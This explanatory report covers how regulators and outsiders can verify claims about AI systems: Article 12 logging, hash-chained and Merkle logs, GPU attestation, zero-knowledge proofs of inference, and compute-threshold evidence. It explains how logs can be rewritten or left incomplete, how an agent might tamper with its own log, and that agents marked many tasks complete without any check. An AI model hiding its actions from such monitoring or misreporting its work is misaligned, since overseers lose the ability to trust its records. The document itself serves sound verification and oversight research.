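Some developers disclose which models' outputs they trained on. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a report carried by NDTV. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Comparing the model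 files might reveal that their model descended from Qwen, because fine-tuning leaves most of the original weights nearly unchanged. But a verifier would have to read the paper to learn that they had also used o1's answers.

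## What can logs prove about how a system behaved?

Part (d) of the example claim is that the monitoring was on. Hashes can show which model Company X loaded onto its servers, but not what happened after that. To check part (d), a verifier would have to look at the company's logs, the records a system makes automatically as it runs. The log of a misuse monitor, for example, might have one entry for each conversation the monitor scanned, with the time and result.

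Most companies already keep logs to help them find faults, but they normally write and store these logs themselves and can usually edit them.

### What Article 12 requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs. A system is high-risk because of how it is used, such as to screen job applicants, so a general chatbot like Company X's may not be covered.

Article 12, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider follow the system after selling it, and help the organisation using the system monitor it.

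The third paragraph of Article 12 lists what a log must contain, but only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. The article has no such list for other systems, such as hiring tools.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Regulators can ask for them. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that both rules cover only logs under the provider's control. A regulator may therefore have to get the rest from the provider's customers. The paper also notes that the Act's articles on documentation and record-keeping use the word "traceability" once and never define it.

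A log can therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12 without being very useful. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such a log may fail to support the human oversight that another article of the Act requires. Suppose a hiring tool's log records the time and score for each of 4,000 applicants, but not whether a recruiter looked at a score before rejecting someone. Nobody could use that log to find out whether a person was really involved.

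Basic logging takes little work to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company where two developers set up a logging tool in about 32 person-hours. The tool recorded which customer organisation was using the system, but not which person. Identifying individuals, as Article 12 requires for biometric systems, would have meant changing how people log in and might have caused privacy problems.

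The logging rules apply from December 2027 for uses like hiring and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards fill in some of the detail. CEN, the European standards body, circulated *prEN 18229-1* for comment in May 2026. It is meant for the AI Act, and if the European Commission cites the final version in the Official Journal, companies that follow it will have a legal presumption of compliance. The other draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, is the European edition of an international draft. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and *prEN 18229-1* ties it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026, and CEN expects to publish both in mid-2027.

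The European draft defines an event broadly, as a change of state "of any type" or a change in a set of circumstances. A new sensor reading, a drop in accuracy or a change in security status would count. An expected change that doesn't happen would also count, which is useful for part (d). If a monitor is supposed to report every minute, a minute without a report is an event that the system can log.

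The provider then has to decide how much traceability the system needs. It identifies the situations in which the system could hurt someone or interfere with their rights, and answers questions about the kind of harm. Some answers trigger extra requirements. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Suppose a medical system misses a tumour that doctors find two years later. Logs kept for only six months would be gone by then, but a provider that followed the draft should still have its logs if it correctly estimated how long such a mistake takes to discover.

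The draft also defines traceability, which the Act does not. The logs must allow a regulator or the provider to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if it lets them verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These two conditions are close to parts (a) and (d) of the example claim. An inspector could test the logs by trying to work out from one day's entries which version was running.

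The international draft requires each organisation to identify its own security and privacy requirements for protecting logs. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, adds that logs kept for legal reasons need persistent storage and secure backups, and that the organisation must have rules on who can read, write or delete them.

### What providers still decide

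The drafts leave many of the important choices to the provider.

| Question | What the Act and the drafts require | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which events go in the log? | Events relevant to risk, monitoring and substantial changes | Which events are relevant |
| How long must the logs last? | At least six months, and longer if harm is irreversible | How long the harm would take to identify |
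| How exact are the timestamps? | Exact enough for the event and the system's purpose | The precision |
| What format do the logs use? | No fixed structure | The format |

Some of this freedom is sensible, since a spam filter and a surgical robot need very different logs. The international draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. It also requires providers to justify their criteria in the technical documentation, along with any memory limits and their plans for when the log fills up, so an inspector who disagrees with their choices at least has written reasons to challenge.

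The lack of a common format is harder to defend. An earlier proposal for a logging standard, BSI's *AI system logging*, was to include machine-readable schemas, which would have let an auditor check every company's logs with the same program. The international draft only gives an example data structure in an annex, so an auditor might have to write a separate program for each client.

Providers also have to decide whether to log their use of suppliers' models. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for hiring tools, includes an item on whether the logs record each request to an outside model and the model version used. If a hiring tool runs on another company's model and that company updates it, the tool may start scoring applicants differently even though its provider changed nothing. If the log omits the version, a rejected applicant's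 lawyer may never find out which one produced the score.

Programs can check for missing details like this. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) turned rules into automatic tests, such as whether each decision record links to the model that made the decision. The system caught the planted faults, usually in well under a second, but it was tried on only seven hand-made cases, all about sharing out computer time. The AI service also supplies the records, so a service that left out a decision would avoid the test.

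### How to make a log tamper-evident

Even a detailed log isn't good evidence if the company can quietly edit it afterwards. One remedy is a hash chain, in which the program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together. Here is a short chain for Company X's monitor, with made-up hashes:

1. "09:00 monitor on" has the hash 7c1d.
2. "09:20 monitor off", combined with 7c1d, has the hash e802.
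3. "11:45 monitor on", combined with e802, has the hash 3fa6.

If an employee later changes 09:20 to 11:40 to hide more than two hours without monitoring, the second entry will no longer produce the hash e802. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

The employee could hide the change by recomputing every hash from the second entry onwards, which would make the chain consistent again. A prototype in *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) checked about 126,000 entries a second, so rebuilding a chain of a million entries would probably take less than a minute. Only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere can reveal a complete rewrite, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges of its own hash-chained log.

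The company therefore needs an outside witness, such as a regulator or a time-stamping service. If Company X sends the witness its latest hash every midnight, that hash fixes the whole history up to then, because it depends on every earlier entry. The company can rewrite only the entries added since, at most a day's worth. Sending the hash every hour would cut this to an hour's worth. The witness stores 32 bytes each time and learns nothing about the log's contents.

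*Mandato* (2026) proposes using officially approved time-stamping services in the EU, because European law presumes that records stamped by these services are intact. In court, the burden of proof would fall on anyone who disputed this, rather than on the company.

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry, since the verifier may have to recompute a long stretch of the log. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the program:

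1. hashes each entry separately;
2. combines the hashes of A and B into one hash, and those of C and D into another;
3. combines these two into a single hash, called the root, which the company sends to the witness.

To prove that C is in the log, the company supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with the supplied hashes to compute the root, and compares that root with the witness's copy. A log of four entries needs two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, which is 640 bytes. Company X could use such a proof to show a customer that the monitor had recorded their conversation, without showing them anyone else's.

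Certificate Transparency already uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Anyone can ask for a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers have to compare the Merkle roots they receive.

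### What a tamper-evident log can miss

The major browsers reject most website certificates that aren't in a public log, so a website owner gains nothing by leaving one out. AI conversations lack this advantage because a chatbot conversation works just as well if nobody records it.

If Company X switched off its monitor and the monitor's log together, the chain would continue from the last entry when they came back on, and every hash would match, including the witness's. A tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered the recorded entries after the company lodged the hash, but not that the company recorded everything or that the entries were true when it wrote them.

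*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on the software that runs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks using tools like a web browser). Researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that this software kept about itself. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, but a hash chain would be expected to miss these cases because it can only detect changes to entries that already exist.

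The paper also proves in general that if a company leaves a forbidden action out of its log, neither its signed entries nor the witness's hashes change, so the evidence looks the same as an honest company's. It is therefore easier to prove that a company broke a promise than that it kept one. One authentic record of an action, along with a complete list of what the company permitted, can show that the action was forbidden. To show that no forbidden action occurred, a verifier needs independent records in which one would have appeared.

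Developers of these logs differ in how they describe this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its design doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That can be true only of actions that pass through its checkpoint, because the log would have no entry for anything an agent did by another route.

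The word "integrity" makes the confusion worse. Security engineers often use it to mean that nobody has altered a file, but the European draft defines it as "accuracy and completeness", a much stronger property. When a company advertises the integrity of its hash-chained logs, the logs may be unaltered but still inaccurate or incomplete.

Entries can also be wrong from the start without anyone lying. Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 real sessions in which AI agents wrote and edited software. Of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded each change when the agent requested it would list those 40 as done, and a hash chain would preserve the mistake. Similarly, a "monitor on" entry shows only that a program wrote those words. The monitor might have been running with a broken filter that never flagged anything.

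### How to catch missing entries

The simplest way to detect conversations missing from a log is to number them in sequence. If Company X's servers assign the numbers and the monitor logs them, a jump from 5521 to 5523 shows that the monitor missed a conversation. This works only if every conversation gets a number, since conversations on a second set of servers without numbering would leave no gap in the log.

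Records kept outside Company X can reveal unnumbered conversations. Customers can keep copies of what they asked and when. A regulator could also open ordinary accounts, hold conversations, and later ask Company X for the matching log entries with Merkle proofs. A set of 100 test conversations would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that the monitor missed if it had skipped 5% of conversations at random, but only about a 10% chance if it had skipped one in a thousand.

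The regulator would need to make the accounts look like anyone else's, or the company could monitor them more carefully. It would also need to ensure that the company lodges its root with the witness before being asked for the entries, or the company could add entries afterwards.

Another remedy is to keep the log where the AI system can't reach it. The *aiAuthZ* design puts the log and the rules on a separate machine from the agent, and the agent holds none of the keys. This should stop an agent from tampering with the log to hide its actions, but the company still controls both machines. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs the log, others still have to trust the operator, even if the log is tamper-evident. Removing that need requires someone else to do the recording, or hardware that the operator can't alter.

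A company can also make logging a condition of high-risk actions, such as prescribing a drug. In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, the agent doesn't hold the passwords or keys for these actions and must send each request to a central hub. The hub gives the request a random identifier and checks that every supporting statement includes it. If the request meets the rules, the hub performs the action or gives the agent a narrow permit, and logs the decision. As long as only the hub holds the keys, the agent can't take one of these actions without a logged decision.

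Company X could adapt this for its chatbot by holding back each answer until the monitor had logged the conversation, which would cause a short delay. It would still have to convince outsiders that all its servers worked this way. For agents, the hub covers only actions the company has classed as high-risk, and Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each look legitimate.

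### Privacy and trade secrets

The logs most useful to a verifier are often the most dangerous to keep because they can contain sensitive information. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal problems, and companies paste in their source code. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 log records, from 16 of the 45 sessions. Many were repeats, and the clearest matches came from only five different keys, but a single working key could give a thief access.

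The prototype avoids this by storing no content. It records that an agent edited a certain file at a certain time. These records took up a fifth of the space of the raw logs and contained none of the suspicious text. But if the edit turned out to be harmful, an investigator would need another source to find out what the agent had written.

Data protection law often lets people demand that a company delete their data, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain. The usual solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the chain, which remains valid after the company deletes the text. The *aiAuthZ* design also adds an entry recording each round of deletions, so that nobody can claim the deleted text was missing from the original log.

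If the deleted text was a name or a "yes", someone could recover it by hashing likely answers until one matched the stored hash. The program can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, then deleting the number along with the text. Deletion can also destroy the evidence of a mistake, which is a problem if the harm takes years to appear.

Logs can also expose trade secrets, and criminals could learn from a misuse monitor's log which requests the monitor catches and which it lets through. According to VDE, the international draft gives outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

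A Merkle tree lets a company reveal a few log entries and prove that they belong to the full log. The auditor has to choose the entries, since a company could find 200 good ones in a million. If the auditor picks 200 at random and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1.5% of the recorded entries have a problem. A flaw that affected one conversation in 10,000 would probably be missing from the sample.

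### Recording what AI agents do

Agents make it harder to prove from logs how a system behaved, because one task can involve hundreds of actions in several programs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* found that the AI Act's articles on record-keeping never mention agents. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures all of it, and an investigator has to piece the decision together from each agent's records.

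A log of a model's written reasoning may not show how the model made a decision. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Many of the 2026 proposals focus on logging actions instead. In *Mandato*, for example, each record contains the time, the action the agent requested, the permission it relied on, how each rule applied, and the outcome.

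The same action can look different in different logs. An agent can publish code by typing a command, typing it inside another command, or clicking a button in a browser. If a manager approves one of these forms, software that compares only the text may not recognise the others as the same action, and a rule against publishing may miss them. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) proposes converting every form into one standard record and attaching approvals to the hash of that record.

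In a test with 384 variants of 96 scenarios, CAVA recognised the same action in different forms, while two simple text-matching methods failed. The result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Wang's company sells a product built on CAVA, the scenarios were representative examples, not a sample of real work, and the public test left out the software that interprets actions in the commercial version. Wang also acknowledges that CAVA can't enforce anything where it can only observe an agent.

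Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that a draft log format for agents, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, included no evaluation.

Khan and Kumar K S have the best evidence from real work, although they studied their own sessions and other teams may work differently. Their agents used tools more than 20,000 times between April and October 2026. The researchers identified 322 tasks that an agent marked as complete after editing code, and checked whether a test or anything else had verified the work between the edit and the completion mark. They found no verification for 186 of the tasks (58%). The code may have been fine in many of those cases, and the researchers' software sometimes misjudged what counted as a check. But an auditor who relied on the agents' own entries would have counted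 all 322 tasks as finished.

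## What can hardware and cryptographic proofs show about training and use?

Company X's own computers produce most of the hashes and logs in its chain of records, so it could sign a statement that its servers loaded weights a83f, the version the laboratory tested, while they were actually running c5d2. A verifier can get evidence from the computation itself through chips that attest to what they are running and mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer.

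### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area inside a chip. It encrypts its memory, so even the server's operating system can't read it, and it keeps a hash of the code it loaded, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check that hash.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether one of Company X's servers is running a83f:

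1. The manufacturer builds into the chip a secret key that its owner can't read, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement. The software then hashes the weights and adds a83f to the record.
3. The regulator sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the weights and the random number.
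5. The regulator checks that the certificate came from the manufacturer, that the signature is valid, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches a program it has examined.

Without the challenge, Company X could save a report from March, when the server really was running a83f, and send it again in June. The last check is just as important, because the regulator can't learn anything from a measurement unless somebody it trusts has read the program and confirmed that the program hashes the weights correctly and can't swap them later.

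The report also covers only one server. Company X could attest honestly on that server and send its users to another. To prevent this, the protected program can create a key for encrypted connections and include it in the report. A user whose app checks the key then knows the conversation is going to the attested machine.

The regulator still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some protected hardware. Manufacturers designed these protections mainly to shield cloud customers from each other and from the cloud company's software, but here the party that might cheat has physical access to the machines.

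### What current chips support

AI companies do most of their training and serving on GPUs, chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia's Hopper generation brought trusted execution environments (TEEs) to commercial GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April survey by Ansari (2026), reported that TEEs did not yet work across several GPUs, which would rule out using them for most large models.

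*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a mode on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs that gives one customer all the GPUs attached to a server, and a newer mode on the Blackwell B300 that divides a server's GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. The customer can check that the protection is on and that the links between the GPUs are working. Attestation doesn't yet cover the program that manages those links, its settings or the routes it sets up.

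Eight GPUs are enough to serve many models, so attestation could already support part (a) for those models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs across many servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers both training and serving, but only on eight chips in one machine. It measures speed, assumes the chips' security works, and leaves out traffic between machines and the time attestation takes. Earlier tests on Hopper GPUs found that protected chips ran heavy calculations at close to normal speed but slowed down more when they moved a lot of data in and out.

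### What the feasibility surveys rate as ready

Ansari's April survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI. Some get different ratings for basic and advanced versions. The table lists the mechanisms that matter most for a verifier.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspections |
| Near-term | Registries of chips, location checks by software, attestation based on existing commercial TEEs |
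| Requires research and development | Attestation that could withstand a determined government, proof of training, counters on the chip that meter its use |
| Speculative | Training runs that can't start until several parties sign, limits built into chips on how they connect |

The survey's lowest rating is "speculative", which means that someone has proposed the idea without a clear way to build it, so nothing in the survey is rated infeasible.

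Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a companion survey from September, rates 20 mechanisms for models in use. The underlying technology for 15 of them is already on sale, but none of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

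### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets Company X convince other people that it carried out a computation correctly while keeping some of the inputs, such as the weights, secret. The people checking it don't have to trust any chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main steps:

1. Company X publishes a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, this ties the company to one set of weights, but it also lets the company prove facts about them without showing them.
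2. It runs the model on a user's prompt and expresses the whole computation as a very long list of equations.
3. It produces a proof that it knows numbers that satisfy every equation, including the hidden weights and all the intermediate results.
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

The user can check the proof without redoing the work because random questions quickly expose a false answer. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. If Company X claims that a sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) has a certain value, a method called sumcheck can test the claim in 20 short rounds. In each round, Company X sends a small formula, such as a quadratic, and the user tests it at a random point.

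If the claimed sum is false, Company X has to send a false quadratic in some round. The false quadratic can agree with the true one at no more than two points. If the verifier picks a point at random from about two billion, the false quadratic has roughly a one in a billion chance of passing that round, and real systems pick from far more points. In practice, a program derives the random points from a hash of the proof so far, so Company X can finish the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

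Producing the proof is the slow part. AI chips are fast because they work with short, approximate numbers, while a proof needs exact arithmetic, sometimes on numbers 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) needs about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the program handles one layer of the model at a time.

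### What proofs cost now

The largest model in the published tests is Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a reply came from the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. Generating proofs takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

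An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That would take about nine seconds at FlashProve's speed.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that generates proofs for replies from models with about 32 billion parameters, at 41 to 50 times the normal computing time. Proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they leak a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models.

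| System | What it proves | Largest model | Cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | A token came from the committed model | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | Yes |
| Sable | A whole reply came from the committed model | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal time | No |
| VeriLoRA | The company carried out one fine-tuning step correctly | 13 billion | About 1,000 times normal time | Yes |

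These proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one most companies serve. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, to avoid differences in rounding. A company would have to serve that version for a proof to cover its users' answers. On a standard text, the most likely token was the same in Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model as in the original 86.3% of the time.

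FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It also covers only replies in which the model always picks the most likely next token, which chatbots usually don't do. By default, Solberg notes, each proof checks only one token, and FlashProve still accepts a reply that the company has cut short. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

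Company X could log a hash of every reply and prove only those a regulator later chose at random, say one in a thousand. With FlashProve's overhead, this would add roughly 7% to 9% to its GPU time. A million replies would give 1,000 checks. If Company X had secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, its chance of passing every check would be about one in 23,000. This would only work if the prototype's limits were removed and Company X kept enough information to reproduce each reply.

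Researchers have also tried to reduce the work by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of a model's layers, and includes one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove a computation by a model with 7 billion parameters. The newer method's guarantee rests on less secure assumptions, so it is better suited to routine checks than to a dispute with a rival who has a lot to gain from cheating.

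Cryptographic proofs are much further behind for training than for use. Researchers have produced proofs only for individual fine-tuning steps that change a small add-on to the model. If the same overhead of about 1,000 times applied to a 30-day training run, the proof would take about 82 years on the same chips.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses some inputs, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. The computation needed for the proof therefore doesn't depend on how long training took. The largest configuration has 13 billion parameters, but its reported time is a sum of separate operations timed on made-up data. Such a proof also can't show what data or computing power went into the weights, which is the subject of part (c).

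### Attested tests

To check the test results in part (b), an outside tester usually has to give the company its private test questions or get access to the company's private weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside a TEE, so that neither side has to reveal these to the other.

Company X and the laboratory would first attest the TEE and confirm that it contains a testing program they have both read. Company X would then send its encrypted weights, and the laboratory its encrypted questions. The program would run the test and sign a report containing the score and the hashes of the weights, the questions and the program. The laboratory would learn the score without seeing the weights, and Company X wouldn't see the questions, so it couldn't train on them.

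An attested score could still be the best of 20 attempts. The laboratory can prevent this by holding the key that decrypts the questions and releasing it for only one run. Like any other test report, the signed report should also cover the filters and hidden instructions.

Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same job without requiring anyone to trust a chip, and the computation they require matters less here than in everyday use. FlashProve would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU to prove a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each 1,024 tokens long. Proving one token is enough for each answer. A test in which an AI agent spends hours trying to break into a network is far beyond what the prototype can handle.

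Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. The test report and the proofs of users' replies connect parts (a) and (b) if they refer to the same cryptographic commitment. No proof about the computation can show whether the test questions were any good, which is part (e).

### Checking a computing-power threshold

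Part (c) includes the computing power the company declared. When a developer reports a total above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer has extra duties.

Suppose Company X trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

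10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

This is just over the threshold. If Company X declares only 20 of the 30 days, the total falls to 6.9 × 10²⁴ and the model appears to be exempt.

The regulator could compare the declaration with several kinds of evidence. The electricity figures assume that each chip uses one kilowatt, including its share of cooling.

| Evidence | If training took 20 days | If it took 30 days |
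|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 4.8 million | 7.2 million |
| Electricity | 4,800 megawatt-hours | 7,200 megawatt-hours |
| Attested workloads | Other jobs account for the last ten days | Training continues, or the reports stop |

A chip count gives only the maximum amount of computing, so it shows that Company X could have passed the threshold in a month, but not whether it did. If Company X rented the chips, the billing records that cloud providers already keep would show how many hours it used them. These records don't cover chips that a company owns, and most frontier developers could spread their work over several providers.

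Electricity meters also cover chips that a company owns. The extra 2,400 megawatt-hours would show the chips were busy for the last ten days, but Company X could say it was serving customers or running a different experiment. Ansari found no published study of how often other heavy computing looks like AI training in power readings. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it.

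Attested workloads could help check Company X's excuse, because the chips would sign a record of what they ran in those ten days. The regulator would have to account for all 7.2 million chip-hours, since Company X could choose not to attest the ones it wanted to hide. Today's protection covers groups of up to eight GPUs, so the cluster would produce reports from at least 1,250 separate groups, and those reports would not prove how the groups worked together.

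A smaller lie would be harder to catch. If Company X declared all 30 days but understated each chip's speed by 4%, its declared total would be 9.95 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The chip-hours and electricity use would both still match the declaration. Chips such as the H100 already have counters that track operations, but chipmakers built these counters to find faults, and a chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. Ansari estimates that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

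The regulator could also estimate the total number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8.64 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.64 × 10¹²), or about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. The weights file shows the number of parameters, and a signed dataset record could help establish the number of tokens. The estimate is too rough to settle a dispute over 4%, but it would reveal if a company had omitted a third of its training from its reported total.

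Some developers could stay under the threshold without lying about any single run. They could train a large model, never release it, and distill it into a smaller one that took less computing power to train. They could also split the training between providers. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have looked like 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each.

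### When the threshold misses its target

Even perfect measurement of computing power would be of limited use if computing power is a poor guide to danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world, but a rule with a 10²⁶ threshold would not have covered them, even if the regulator had flawless evidence.

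Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The models Kaplan described could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would. But some of them used much less than 10²⁶, and if training methods keep improving, a lower threshold will eventually miss capable models too.

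Thresholds also don't account for what happens after training. A model often does better if it can reason for longer or try a problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one go, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation while answering.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring pretraining loss instead, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. It would capture improvements in method that a count of operations misses. But developers measure loss on different data and split text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

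Loss also doesn't capture the effect of later training, in which developers teach models to reason and complete tasks. In Kaplan's example, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on an index of abilities (137 against 149). A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and outside auditors based at the company.

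*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends counting operations as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and recommends that regulators update the threshold and add other measures. This seems the best use for the count, because regulators can estimate the computing power a model will need before it exists, but can test its abilities only afterward. However, the filter misses some of the most capable models, so it can't be the only way to select models for closer review.

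### Agreements between states

Two governments that wanted to limit AI training could use the same evidence, but they would find it harder to agree on whose hardware to trust. Neither China nor the US would have much reason to believe a report signed with a key that a company from the other country had built into the chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, using equipment that doesn't depend on a processor both sides trust. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but someone would still have to check that they match the declared work. An older proposal is to rerun samples of the work on a neutral cluster that both governments have inspected.

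Governments would also need to find the chips. Ansari rates a shared registry as near-term, and a check on a chip's location as nearly ready. The check times the chip's reply to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers for these checks might cost less than $1 million over several years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys the tools for such agreements, leaves out consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, so a state might still have untracked computing power.

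The tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. If meters on chips take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, any earlier agreement would have to rely mainly on inspections, chip records and electricity readings. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last, because it depends on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US to speed up work on verification now so that governments have the option of an agreement later.

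Hardware for verifying a treaty may not need to be impossible to break into. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be very expensive. Ansari argues for chips that show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. An inspector could then examine a random sample. This wouldn't help against a flaw that somebody added at the factory, which would affect every chip and leave no broken seals.

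### Surveillance, cost and control over chips

Some people object that monitoring computing power means monitoring the people who use it. Cloud records can reveal a company's plans, and records of conversations can reveal much more. One reply is that a cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours and warn the regulator when the total nears a threshold, without looking at any data or code. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can also keep a model's weights secret. But a regulator needs the prompt and the reply to check a FlashProve proof, so it should use its own test conversations where it can. Ansari doubts that any design can offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

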